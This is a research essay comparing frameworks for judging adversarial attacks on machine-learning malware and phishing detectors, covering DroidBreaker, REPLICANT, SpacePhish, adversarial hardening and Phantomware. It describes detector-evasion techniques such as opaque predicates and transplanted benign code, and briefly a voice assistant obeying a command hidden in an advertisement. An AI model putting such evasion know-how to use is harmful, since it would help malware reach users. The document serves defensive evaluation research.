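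Ideally, researchers who did not design the attack would test every app that evaded the detector, so there would be no need to multiply averages. The main obstacle is the amount of testing required. *PhantomCall* tested at most 300 programs per setting because each needed three sandbox runs, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* tested a random 10% of its evasive programs.

Even this test could miss damage to code that runs only on a certain date or after a command from the attacker's server. For code that no test reaches, the analyst still has to argue that the alteration preserves behavior by construction. The results for MalGuise and the 2020 attack show why that argument needs testing wherever possible.

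## Whether an attack must look plausible and survive preprocessing

An altered app can behave exactly as before and still look odd, for example because it requests permissions it never uses or carries code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues accept such an app as an attack only if a human inspector would take it for an ordinary app (plausibility, Π) and the expected cleaning steps would not undo the alteration (robustness to preprocessing, Λ). Scano and colleagues agree that the attacker's changes must be feasible and preserve behaviour, but reject plausibility and robustness to preprocessing as strict requirements.

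Their own attack, DroidBreaker, adds API calls in code that never runs and can give parts of an app meaningless names. A cleaning tool might remove the added calls, and an analyst might find the names suspicious. If Γ required the app to survive that tool or look plausible to that analyst, the app would no longer count as an attack, even if it evaded Drebin.

### Would a simple filter stop the attack?

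Pierazzi and colleagues prefer attacks that avoid brittle features, which a simple filter can remove, but they concede that an attacker may need such features to demonstrate a model's weakness. They add that defenders can use the list of preprocessing steps to identify features that are easy to abuse.

Scano and colleagues reply that no machine-learning malware detector has yet adopted these cleaning steps. They support this broad claim with only two detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, both of which are research systems. Even if the claim is true, a defender could add cleaning steps later, and the 2020 requirement is meant to exclude attacks that would then fail.

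Commercial antivirus products provide some indirect evidence. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to the products on VirusTotal, and the average detection rate was 27%. After DroidBreaker altered the apps, using at most 10 queries for each, the rate fell to 13%. Any altered app needs a new digital signature, and re-signing alone lowered the rate to 22%. Whatever cleaning these products do, it did not prevent a large drop in detection. But the researchers could not see inside the products, so some may still have flagged the altered apps because they undid the changes.

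Scano and colleagues also argue that cleaning is difficult, because a tool that reads an app without running it may have trouble telling which code is unreachable. The operating system can call some functions directly, and an app can look up others by name while it runs. A tool that misses these calls may delete code the app needs.

Pierazzi and colleagues exploited the same difficulty in their 2020 attack. They guarded the added code with opaque predicates, which are conditions that are always false but that an analysis tool cannot easily recognise as false. The difficulty of cleaning is a reason to think that a careful attack can satisfy Λ and to doubt that defenders will do the cleaning.

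However, a defender doesn't need a perfect tool. Removing only plainly unreachable code would still defeat the crudest attacks. Mistakes also matter less if the defender cleans only the copy sent to the classifier, since the user's app stays intact. The main danger is then that the tool deletes malicious code before classification.

### Two versions of the preprocessing condition

The 2020 condition, A(𝐓(z)) = 𝐓(z), is strict, since each cleaning step must leave the altered object untouched. An attacker usually needs only the cleaned object to evade the detector:

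f_t(φ(A(𝐓(z)))) < 0 for every A in Λ

An attacker who wants a safety margin can replace 0 with −κ. Any evasive object that meets the strict condition also meets this weaker one, because the classifier receives the same object with or without cleaning. The reverse does not hold, as the toy detector shows. Suppose again that transformation B adds unreachable code, and that the cleaning tool removes this code and changes nothing else:

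| Transformations | Score before cleaning | Score after cleaning | Strict condition | Weaker condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.5 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails |
| A and C | −0.5 | −0.5 | Holds | Holds |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails |
| A, B and C | −1.5 | −0.5 | Fails | Holds |

With all three transformations, the program loses the benefit of B but still evades the detector. The strict condition rejects it anyway.

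Ordinary objects can fail the strict condition too. If the original program in the toy example already contained unreachable code, the tool would change every version of it, including the unaltered one. No attack would then be valid, even though A and C might still evade the detector after cleaning.

Quiring and colleagues provide a real example. They trained a classifier to identify programmers from the layout of their source code alone. It named the right author for 27.5% of them, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the files. The tool had evidently changed many files that no attacker had touched. Their main attack avoids this problem because the targeted classifiers ignore layout. Formatting changes the file but should leave its feature vector the same:

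φ(A(𝐓(z))) = φ(𝐓(z))

This condition lies between the other two. It permits changes to the object as long as the classifier cannot register them.

For some tools, choosing the strict condition over the weaker one makes little difference to whether an attack exists. Running a typical code formatter twice, for example, gives the same result as running it once. If an attacker's altered file still evades detection after formatting, the attacker can format it in advance and submit the result, which meets the strict condition. This works only if the attacker has access to the tool and the formatted file still passes the other tests in Γ. It usually fails for lossy audio compression, which can change a recording again each time it is applied.

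Pierazzi and colleagues mention that attackers can also exploit preprocessing, as in scaling attacks, which rely on how an image is resized before classification. Such an image may evade the classifier only after resizing. If Λ includes resizing, the strict condition excludes the attack, while the weaker one admits it. An analyst who also wants the image to evade a system that skips resizing can add to Λ an operator that leaves its input unchanged.

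In some settings, the weaker condition needs two additions. If a defender runs several tools in a row, Λ should include the whole sequence, because an object may survive each tool separately but not all of them together. If users receive the cleaned object instead of the original, the cleaned version must also pass the behaviour tests in Υ. For example, a mail filter that rebuilds every attached document might let a malicious one through after removing the harmful part.

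The strict condition suits a defender who rejects every object that the cleaning tool would change, but this defender would also reject many benign objects. The "absent artifacts" condition that Cortellazzi and colleagues use instead could have a similar drawback, because benign apps can contain unused code too.

### Who inspects the object?

On plausibility, Scano and colleagues argue that evading a classifier and fooling a person are different goals, and that an altered app may only need to do the former. They cite Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who criticised research on small image changes for having little connection to real security problems. That paper sorts attackers by what they may submit:

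| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example | Human inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given object with changes that no person can detect | None found | Compares it with the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given object with any changes that keep its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match | Viewers, who are on the attacker's side |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards | Guards, who oppose the attacker |
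| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | Spam or malware | Depends on the case |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | None |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found none. Scano and colleagues cite their paper for finding no compelling example in which an attack has to be imperceptible, but that finding covers only indistinguishable perturbations. Plausibility is closer to the non-suspicious category, because Π only requires the altered app to look like an ordinary app, not like the original malware.

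Gilmer and colleagues' paper does offer some support for non-suspicious attacks, although they describe their examples as sketches. In one, a voice assistant obeys a command hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement. The example works only if they assume that someone is listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud.

The classification of malware is better evidence for Scano and colleagues' view. Gilmer and colleagues place malware in the content-constrained category because its author controls the whole program and only needs it to work. They add that human perception may play no role in such cases.

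Whether a person inspects the object depends on the system in which the classifier is used. An app that an automatic scanner clears may reach users without anyone reading its code, but an investigator who finds the same app on a hacked phone will examine it closely. Sometimes a later inspection makes evasion pointless. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a cheque altered so that a machine reads too large an amount. A teller who looks at the image will see the error, and the bank can reverse the payment.

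They also point out that an attacker can benefit from a less noticeable change without strictly needing one, since the attack may last longer or be easier to deny. The same reasoning applies to plausibility, which an analyst could measure instead of treating as a yes-or-no condition. Let e be the share of altered objects that evade the classifier, r the share of those that a person then inspects, and q the chance that the inspector rejects one. If inspectors choose objects at random, the share that gets past both is

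e(1 − rq)

Suppose that 90% of altered apps evade the classifier. If people inspect 1% of them and reject every one they see, the attacker's success rate falls only to 89.1%. If they inspect all of them and reject 60%, the rate falls to 36%. Choosing whether to include Π is in effect choosing between assuming that a person inspects every object and assuming that nobody inspects any.

### What people notice

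Quiring and colleagues tested plausibility on 15 people (four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists), so Scano and colleagues' claim that earlier work never validated it empirically is too sweeping. Each participant received nine solutions to the same programming problem, all by different authors. Three were unmodified reference examples. Participants knew that three of the other six had been altered and had to decide which.

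The participants classified 60% of the files correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Professionals also scored 60%, while undergraduates scored 66.7% and graduate students 55.6%. Some participants mistook the original programmers' unused type definitions or inconsistent use of operators for signs of tampering.

The result is imprecise because there were so few participants. The standard deviation between them was 21.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 72% for the average, so they may have been guessing or may have had a moderate ability to spot altered code. The test also did not cover an attacker who wants to frame another programmer. In that case, an investigator could compare the suspicious file with the victim's genuine work, but the participants had no other code by the same author.

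In a much larger study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether phishing pages that evade a detector still deceive people, since the human inspector of a phishing page is also its target. They built a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones, then altered phishing pages in four ways to evade it. They also used real pages that had bypassed a commercial detector in July 2022.

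The study split 470 participants into two equal groups. Everyone judged screenshots of 15 pages, each imitating or belonging to a different well-known brand. Seven of the pages were legitimate. For one group, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The other group instead saw four pages altered in the laboratory, one of each kind, and four of the real evasive pages. Yuan and colleagues told everyone that the study was about phishing, so participants were probably more alert than they would be at home.

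Three of the four laboratory alterations deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages. The exception was added typos, which people noticed significantly more often. They tended to overlook a new background image, although it changed far more of the page. Measuring the size of a visible change is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether a page looks genuine.

The real evasive pages were also easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. Attackers evidently use less convincing pages, perhaps because a phishing campaign can succeed even if most visitors aren't fooled. But the alterations may not explain the whole difference. The real pages came from different attackers and covered only 8 of the 15 brands, so they may have been less convincing even before they were altered.

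Yuan and colleagues found three earlier user studies that partly overlapped with theirs. One asked people how closely an altered logo resembled the original, which measures distinguishability more than plausibility. Another used 18 pages that had bypassed one component of a real detector, but included no unaltered phishing pages for comparison.

These results do not transfer easily to malware. A phishing page has to persuade its victim, so an implausible one is less likely to work, but the victim of a malicious app may never see its code. An analyst who does see the code will look for different clues, and experience may help less than expected. In the phishing study, people who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising fakes of it, which Yuan and colleagues suspect was due to overconfidence.

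### Plausibility by construction

The criticism by Scano and colleagues is much stronger for Android apps. Pierazzi and colleagues call the plausibility of their altered apps "guaranteed by construction", but their only checks were the smoke test and the software statistics, and no analyst judged whether the apps looked ordinary.

An app assembled from real code can still look implausible. An analyst might wonder why a torch app contains a large piece of a banking app, even if every line is genuine. Pierazzi and colleagues left obfuscation (making code deliberately hard to read) out of their 2020 attack because antivirus companies often treat it as a sign of malware. Scano and colleagues object that the attack's opaque predicates are themselves a form of obfuscation.

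The same gap affects the other attacks that the 2020 comparison lists as plausible by construction. For the Windows attack that adds API calls, Pierazzi and colleagues record only one thing under plausibility, that the calls raise no errors, which a machine can check.

DroidBreaker's plausibility is equally uncertain. It changes far fewer components than the 2020 attack, so an analyst has less to notice. Its meaningless names could attract attention, but legitimate developers also shorten or scramble names to protect their code.

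### A study that could settle the dispute

A useful study would ask malware analysts to sort apps into benign and malicious with their usual tools and time limits. The set would include benign apps, unaltered malware, copies of that malware rebuilt without changes, and versions altered by DroidBreaker and by the 2020 attack. The unaltered malware is essential because analysts may recognise a malicious app for reasons unrelated to the attack. If they caught the altered versions no more often than the originals, the alterations would not have made the malware more conspicuous.

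Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 60% of apps, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 independent judgements of each kind of app. The source-code study collected 90 judgements in total. Security companies would also have to report how often a person inspects an app that the classifier has passed, because even an obvious alteration matters little if nobody inspects the app.

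Settling the dispute over preprocessing requires a separate experiment. Researchers could run several cleaning tools on benign apps, ordinary malware and altered malware, then count how many altered apps the detector caught again, how much ordinary malware it newly missed and how many more false alarms it raised. If cleaning restored most detections and added few misses or false alarms, analysts would have good reason to include it in Λ. The experiment should let the attacker know which tools the defender uses and adapt to them, because Scano and colleagues expect that DroidBreaker could withstand cleaning by borrowing techniques from earlier attacks.

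## How the definition of a valid attack changes the threat model

The dispute over plausibility and preprocessing matters because the same detector can look weak or strong depending on which altered objects count as attacks. In the toy example, transformations A, B and C have costs of 3, 2 and 2, and the attacker needs at least two of them to bring the score below 0.

If every combination is valid, the lowest-cost evasion uses B and C, with a cost of 4. If the defender's preprocessing strips what B adds, the attacker has to use A and C, which raises the cost to 5. If a deeper behaviour test also shows that C damages the malicious function, only A is left, and the detector still flags the result of using A alone. No valid attack then remains, although a feature-space evaluation would still find one.

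| What counts as valid | Lowest score | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Any vector of zeros and ones | −4.5 | No cost defined |
| Any such vector that keeps x1 | −2.5 | No cost defined |
| Any combination of A, B and C | −1.5 | B and C, cost 4 |
| The same, but preprocessing strips what B adds | −0.5 | A and C, cost 5 |
| The same, and the behaviour test rules out C | 0.5 | None |

Ruling out B alone raises the attacker's cost from 4 to 5. Ruling out C alone also raises it to 5, because A and B still work. Ruling out both makes evasion impossible, so an analyst can't find the combined effect of constraints by measuring each one separately and adding the results.

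*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports two attacks on the same undefended detector of Windows malware. Projected gradient descent in feature space succeeded 100% of the time, while MalGuise, which alters actual programs, succeeded 13% of the time. The requirement to alter actual programs may not explain the whole difference, because the feature-space attacker knew the model's parameters, whereas the MalGuise attacker could only submit programs and read their scores.

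### Where in the pipeline the attacker acts

The frameworks described so far assume that the attacker submits an object and does not interfere with the detector. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) drops that assumption. It divides a phishing detector into stages and classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker makes the change. The last column below applies this scheme to the toy detector, with an integrity check that rejects any vector in which x3 and x5 differ.

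| Space | What the attacker changes | What still limits the change | Lowest toy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The page itself | What a working page allows | −1.5 |
| Preprocessing | The features while the detector computes them | The detector's integrity checks | −3.5 |
| Machine learning | The finished vector, just before the classifier reads it | Nothing | −4.5 |

In the last two rows, the attacker can clear x1 without harming the malicious function, because the object itself does not change. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the inverse feature-mapping problem is irrelevant to an attacker with write access to the detector. In their view, this restores the value of the feature-space studies that Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised. They accept that such an attack is harder, because reaching deeper into the detector requires more control over it. Their example is a phisher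 who has compromised a device that runs the detector locally.

The logic is sound, but it changes what the earlier studies are evidence for. Their feature-space success rates apply to an attacker who can overwrite the feature vector, and don't estimate what an ordinary phisher can do. An attacker with that access may also be able to overwrite the verdict, which would be simpler. Apruzzese and colleagues leave that option out of their scheme because it doesn't involve the machine-learning model. A defender who fears such an intruder has more reason to secure the device than to retrain the classifier.

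Apruzzese and colleagues also compared the spaces experimentally. They built 18 detectors from two collections of web pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (the page's address, its HTML, or both). They ran 12 attacks on each detector and repeated the experiment 50 times with new random samples. In the attacks that take the least effort, the phisher knows some of the features but never sees the detector's output, and so has to guess how to change the page.

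Even attacks based on guesses could succeed. On the Xphish collection, the strongest low-effort attack cut the detection rate of a logistic regression from 86% to 36%, and those of a random forest and a neural network from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo collection, the random forest showed no statistically significant loss (p = 0.22). Apruzzese and colleagues call this immunity, which is too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't exclude a small loss. Some guesses made pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only page addresses caught 56% of the original Xphish pages and about 84% of the altered ones.

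The attacker's position mattered most for the Xphish detectors that used only HTML features. Overwriting those features just before classification defeated all of these detectors, while changes to the page or during preprocessing did much less damage. But deeper access did not always make an attack stronger. The neural network trained on Zenodo withstood changes during preprocessing better than changes to the page by a phisher who knew part of the feature extractor. The researchers' predictions of how edits to a page would alter its features were not exact.

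### Capabilities and strategy

McFadden and colleagues distinguish an attacker's capability set, the modifications it can choose from, from its strategy, the way it chooses among them. Researchers often introduce both at once, so a new attack's higher success rate may come from better choices or merely from more powerful modifications. To separate these effects, McFadden and colleagues compared their attack, REPLICANT, with earlier ones while giving every attack the same capabilities and the same access to the detector.

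The capabilities were pieces of benign code to transplant, as in the 2020 attack, with 3,143 available for the Drebin features. Each attacker could query the target up to 20 times per app and learned only whether it classified the app as benign or malicious. The attacker planned the attack using a surrogate, a substitute detector trained on different data.

The study covered seven Android detectors, three feature spaces and two training years, for a total of 42 targets. The surrogate could also be any of 42 models, so there were 1,764 pairings. McFadden and colleagues ran 379,680 attack evaluations. The table shows the mean percentage of apps that evaded detection, first when the surrogate had the same design, features and training year as the target, then over all pairings.

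| Strategy | Matching surrogate | All pairings |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6 | 78.8 |
| 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| Random choice | 62.6 | 59.4 |

In the last and most informative row, an attacker who picked modifications at random, skipping those that would add nothing or conflict with earlier ones, evaded detection 59.4% of the time. This is three-quarters of REPLICANT's rate, so the capability set and the basic rules for using it account for most of the success. A paper that introduced a random attack with these capabilities could have reported a respectable result by comparing it with an attack that had a weaker set.

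The comparison puts the older attacks, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, at a disadvantage because they rely on the target's confidence scores and here had only the surrogate's. The finding that they perform close to random choice therefore applies to attackers who see only the target's labels.

McFadden and colleagues assume that the modifications preserve behaviour, since transplanted code only adds to an app. They also work out each modification's effect on the features beforehand and evaluate the attacks in feature space. Both choices call for caution, because Scano and colleagues found in their audit that the 2020 transplantation attack had more side effects than predicted and, even after two repairs, preserved the recorded behaviour of only 32 of 50 apps.

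If 64% of REPLICANT's apps also kept working, the share that both evaded detection and worked would be between 43% and 64%, depending on how much the failures overlapped. This is only an illustration, since better transplantation software might break fewer apps. The ranking of strategies is more reliable than the absolute rates because all the attacks drew on the same modifications, although a strategy that makes more modifications per app has more chances to break the app.

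### The frameworks compared

The main frameworks ask the analyst for different things, and each guarantee holds only if the analyst's declaration is correct.

| Framework | What the analyst declares | How validity is checked | What is guaranteed | What is left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four constraints (Pierazzi and colleagues) | Transformations, behaviour tests, plausibility tests and cleaning steps | Tests, or an argument from construction | If no vector that Ω permits is evasive, no valid object is | The attacker's costs, and how thorough the tests must be |
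| Transformation graph (Kulynych and colleagues) | Valid objects, transformations and their costs | The analyst excludes invalid objects from the graph | Minimum cost, if the search uses an admissible heuristic | Evidence that the objects work |
| Manipulation function (Demetrio and colleagues) | A function meant to return only working programs, and its settings | By construction | Every candidate in the search is valid | Plausibility and preprocessing |
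| DroidBreaker (Scano and colleagues) | Small transformations, their effects on the features and a limit on their number | By construction, then by running a sample of apps | An exact answer for linear detectors if transformations do not overlap | Plausibility and preprocessing, which it deliberately does not require |
| Conserved features (Tong and colleagues) | Features that the attacker cannot change alone | Sandbox runs of edited files identify the features | The simulated attacker leaves those features unchanged | Links among the other features |
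| Domain rules (Simonetto and colleagues; Chernikova and Oprea) | Formulas that link features | The software checks or enforces the formulas | Vectors that obey every stated rule | Whether a working object has that vector |
| Evasion space (Apruzzese and colleagues) | The stage at which the attacker acts, and the features the attacker knows | Depends on the stage | With write access, an evasive vector needs no matching page | Costs in actual figures |
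| Capability set (McFadden and colleagues) | A finite list of modifications, and the attacker's knowledge and queries | By construction | Attacks differ only in strategy | Whether the altered apps work, and whether the list is complete |

Most of these declarations are compatible. An analyst could use the four constraints to decide which objects belong in a transformation graph, assign costs to its edges, and then compare several strategies on it. The conflicts are over plausibility, preprocessing, and whether an altered feature vector alone can count as an attack.

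### Hardening against a declared attacker

The choice of valid attacks also determines what a defender learns from adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues hardened the seven detectors over 15 rounds of attack and retraining. They used the Drebin features and gave the attackers full knowledge of the detector. The table shows each attack's average success rate against the seven hardened detectors.

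| Attack used for hardening | REPLICANT succeeds | 2020 attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2020 attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both kinds of training used the same capabilities, so the difference comes from how the attacks chose and combined them. The 2020 attack always picks the modification that helps most, and its examples mostly use the same few modifications. McFadden and colleagues collected REPLICANT's examples while it was still learning and trying many combinations. A defender can therefore declare a broad capability set and still train on a narrow part of it.

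One detector, HCC, did worse than the averages suggest, still letting the 2020 attack through 51.2% of the time after training on REPLICANT. Hardening with REPLICANT also lowered the mean F1 score, which penalizes both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. But over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals on unaltered apps.

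A further experiment tested hardened detectors against an attacker that gains new capabilities. The detectors were trained against half of the capabilities, and when the attacker had the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. The attacker then gained the remaining capabilities in steps of 10% of the full set, without the detectors being retrained. Once the attacker had them all, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time, and the hardening had lost nearly all its benefit against it.

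Detectors trained on the full set of modifications limited REPLICANT to a 9.9% success rate. The detectors failed here because they had not trained on the added modifications.

The toy detector can fail in the same way. In its strictest setting, where the attacker has only A, no valid attack exists. Suppose the attacker then develops transformation D, which has a cost of 4 and sets x4 with code that actually runs. A and D together bring the score to −0.5 at a total cost of 7. The earlier result still holds for an attacker who has only A, but the detector is not safe against one who also has D.

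### When there is no evasive variant to train on

Adversarial training with real objects needs evasive objects to train on, and there may be none. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, puts this formally. Let V(m) be all variants of a malicious program m that keep its function, and let D(m′) be 0 if the detector calls m′ benign and 1 if it calls it malicious. The feasible evasion set is

E(m, D) = {m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0}

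If the detector flags every working variant, E is empty and no attack can produce an evasive example, however long it runs. In the strictest toy setting, V contains only the original program and the result of A, and the detector flags both, so E is empty. Rullo adds that even when E is not empty, no fixed number of steps is enough for every program, detector and attack.

This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often generation fails. A detector that flags everything makes E empty for all malware, which is a sufficient counterexample but has no practical interest. An empty E is also good for the defender with respect to m. But the defender gets no new examples from m, and future malware in the same family may differ from m in ways that V(m) does not include.

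Rullo's experiment suggests that complete failure is rare, at least for the detector he tested. He ran 11 attacks against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, using five programs from each of 57 malware families. Individual attacks often failed, and the least successful produced no evasive variants for 99% of the programs. But together the 11 attacks produced 4,336 evasive variants, about 15 per program, and left only 1.7% of the programs without any.

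The 1.7% could be higher or lower than the true share of programs for which E is empty. Each attack had a limited number of steps, so it may have missed some evasive variants. Rullo also did not run the variants to check that they still worked, which he considered unnecessary for training data. Some programs may therefore have had no working evasive variant even though the attacks found a file that passed the detector.

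Rullo's alternative, Phantomware, avoids files by taking MalConv's internal vectors for benign programs and shifting them in the direction that separates the target malware family from benign software. This always produces training examples, even from a single malicious program. For the 23 families in which MalConv had missed at least one program, retraining on 50 of these examples per family raised the number of test programs detected from 510 to 558 out of 570. The share of benign files wrongly flagged rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%.

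Retraining on the evasive files gave similar results for all but five of those 23 families, so the empty-set argument had little practical effect in this experiment. However, the defender needed 11 attacks and many hours of computing to achieve these results.

### When unrealistic training examples help

Phantomware's vectors need not correspond to any program, which raises the question of when training on such vectors protects against real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For each task, they hardened one classifier with an attack they considered realistic and another with an unrealistic attack that takes less computation. The table shows the percentage of realistic attack examples that each classifier labelled correctly.

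| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews; an attack that swaps in synonyms | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Botnet traffic; FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware; AIMED, which alters real files | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The unrealistic attack on film reviews changed individual characters, which produced obvious typos. The unrealistic attack for the other two tasks was projected gradient descent, and none of the vectors it produced obeyed the domain rules. Complete protection against FENCE therefore came from vectors that could not have been real traffic.

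For malware, the genetic attack MoEvA2 produced vectors that satisfied every stated rule, but training on them did not help either. Accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below the unhardened classifier's. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the examples lie. They compared the directions in which the attacks move an object, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The unrealistic and realistic attacks moved objects in similar directions for text (0.89 to 0.92) and botnet traffic (0.88 to 0.97), but not for malware (0.39).

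They also measured how far each attack moves an object, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. AIMED moved malware 42 times that distance on average, while the unrealistic attacks moved it about 0.02 times that distance. A detector trained on the unrealistic attacks therefore had no training examples similar to the files AIMED produced.

In the toy detector, a simple restriction can bring the direction of a feature-space attack closer to that of the strongest valid attack. That valid attack, A with B and C, changes the features by (0,−1,1,1,1). An unrestricted feature-space attack changes them by (−1,−1,1,1,0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the valid change. If the analyst fixes x1 as a conserved feature, the feature-space change becomes (0,−1,1,1,0) and the similarity rises to 0.87. This fits the finding of Tong and colleagues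 that fixing a few conserved features made feature-space training much more useful against real PDF attacks.

Three tasks are not enough to establish the explanation, and the tasks differ in other ways. FENCE works on vectors, so the one complete success was against an attack in feature space. In the malware test, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on a neural network and used the results to retrain a random forest, which may have made those examples less useful. Still, a defender with even a few real attack examples can easily repeat the comparison of directions and distances before putting much time into retraining. Generating one AIMED example took about 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent.

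### What an evaluation has to declare

A reported success rate has several ingredients, and readers need all of them to interpret it. Let M be the malicious objects in the test, V(z) the valid versions of an object z, and S the attacker's search. The measured rate is

r = (number of z in M for which S finds an evasive object in V(z)) / (number of objects in M)

The defender cares about r\*, the share of objects in M for which V(z) contains an evasive object, whether or not S finds it. If V is correct, r can't exceed r\* because S can't find attacks that don't exist, but r can be lower because S may miss some. A high r is then direct evidence of weakness, while a low r is evidence of strength only if S was exhaustive or came with a proof.

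An analyst who wants to show that a detector is weak should therefore define V strictly and test that the altered objects still work, since broken ones inflate r, while one who wants to show that it is strong should include every doubtful transformation. The plausibility and preprocessing requirements should also depend on the claim. An attack that satisfies both is better evidence of weakness, but a defender who assumes human inspectors or cleaning tools that are not in use will overestimate the detector's strength.

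For M, an evaluation should report how the researchers labelled and selected the objects and what period the objects come from. In REPLICANT's main experiments, an app counted as malware if at least two products on VirusTotal flagged it. Requiring four products raised the mean success rate from 78.8% to 94.1%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this partly to better surrogates, since the stricter rule makes malware easier to recognise. The rate also reached 95.4% on malware three years newer than the target's training data. The denominator of the success rate should also include objects that the attack's software failed to alter.

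For V, readers need the list of transformations, the tests of behaviour and the functional rate, preferably measured on the objects that evaded detection. An evaluation that assumes the transformations preserve behaviour should state this beside the success rate. For S, readers need the attacker's knowledge, point of access, budget and method of choosing. A random strategy with the same capabilities is a useful baseline for measuring how much the method contributes.

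Robustness also depends on how the detector has been updated. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, as is normal to keep up with changing malware. A fixed attack policy had an average success rate of 19.4% against these detectors over three years, compared with 0.1% against hardened detectors without updates. Adding new evasive examples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. A robustness result therefore applies only to a particular version of a detector. The evaluation should also report that version's false-alarm rate, because a detector could prevent all evasion by flagging every app.

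Claims often go further than these declarations allow. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports "near-total immunity" after repeated rounds of attack and retraining, with evasion rates between 0 and 1.89% for three malware families. The study used the same tool, MAB-Malware, to train and test the detectors. The percentages also imply test sets of only about 50 malicious files per family. Zero evasions in 48 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, even against MAB-Malware. The study did show that repeated retraining helps, since one family's evasion rate was 90% after a single round.

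*One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, states a similar finding more carefully. It reports that adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.5 times "against the same set of transformations", which limits the result to attackers who use those transformations.

A complete claim about the toy detector would include three conditions: the attacker knows the detector and can apply A, B and C once each, preprocessing removes unreachable code, and a named behaviour test rules out C. Under these conditions, checking all eight combinations yields no valid evasion for this one object. Anyone who doubts the behaviour test can allow C again and find the attack with cost 5.
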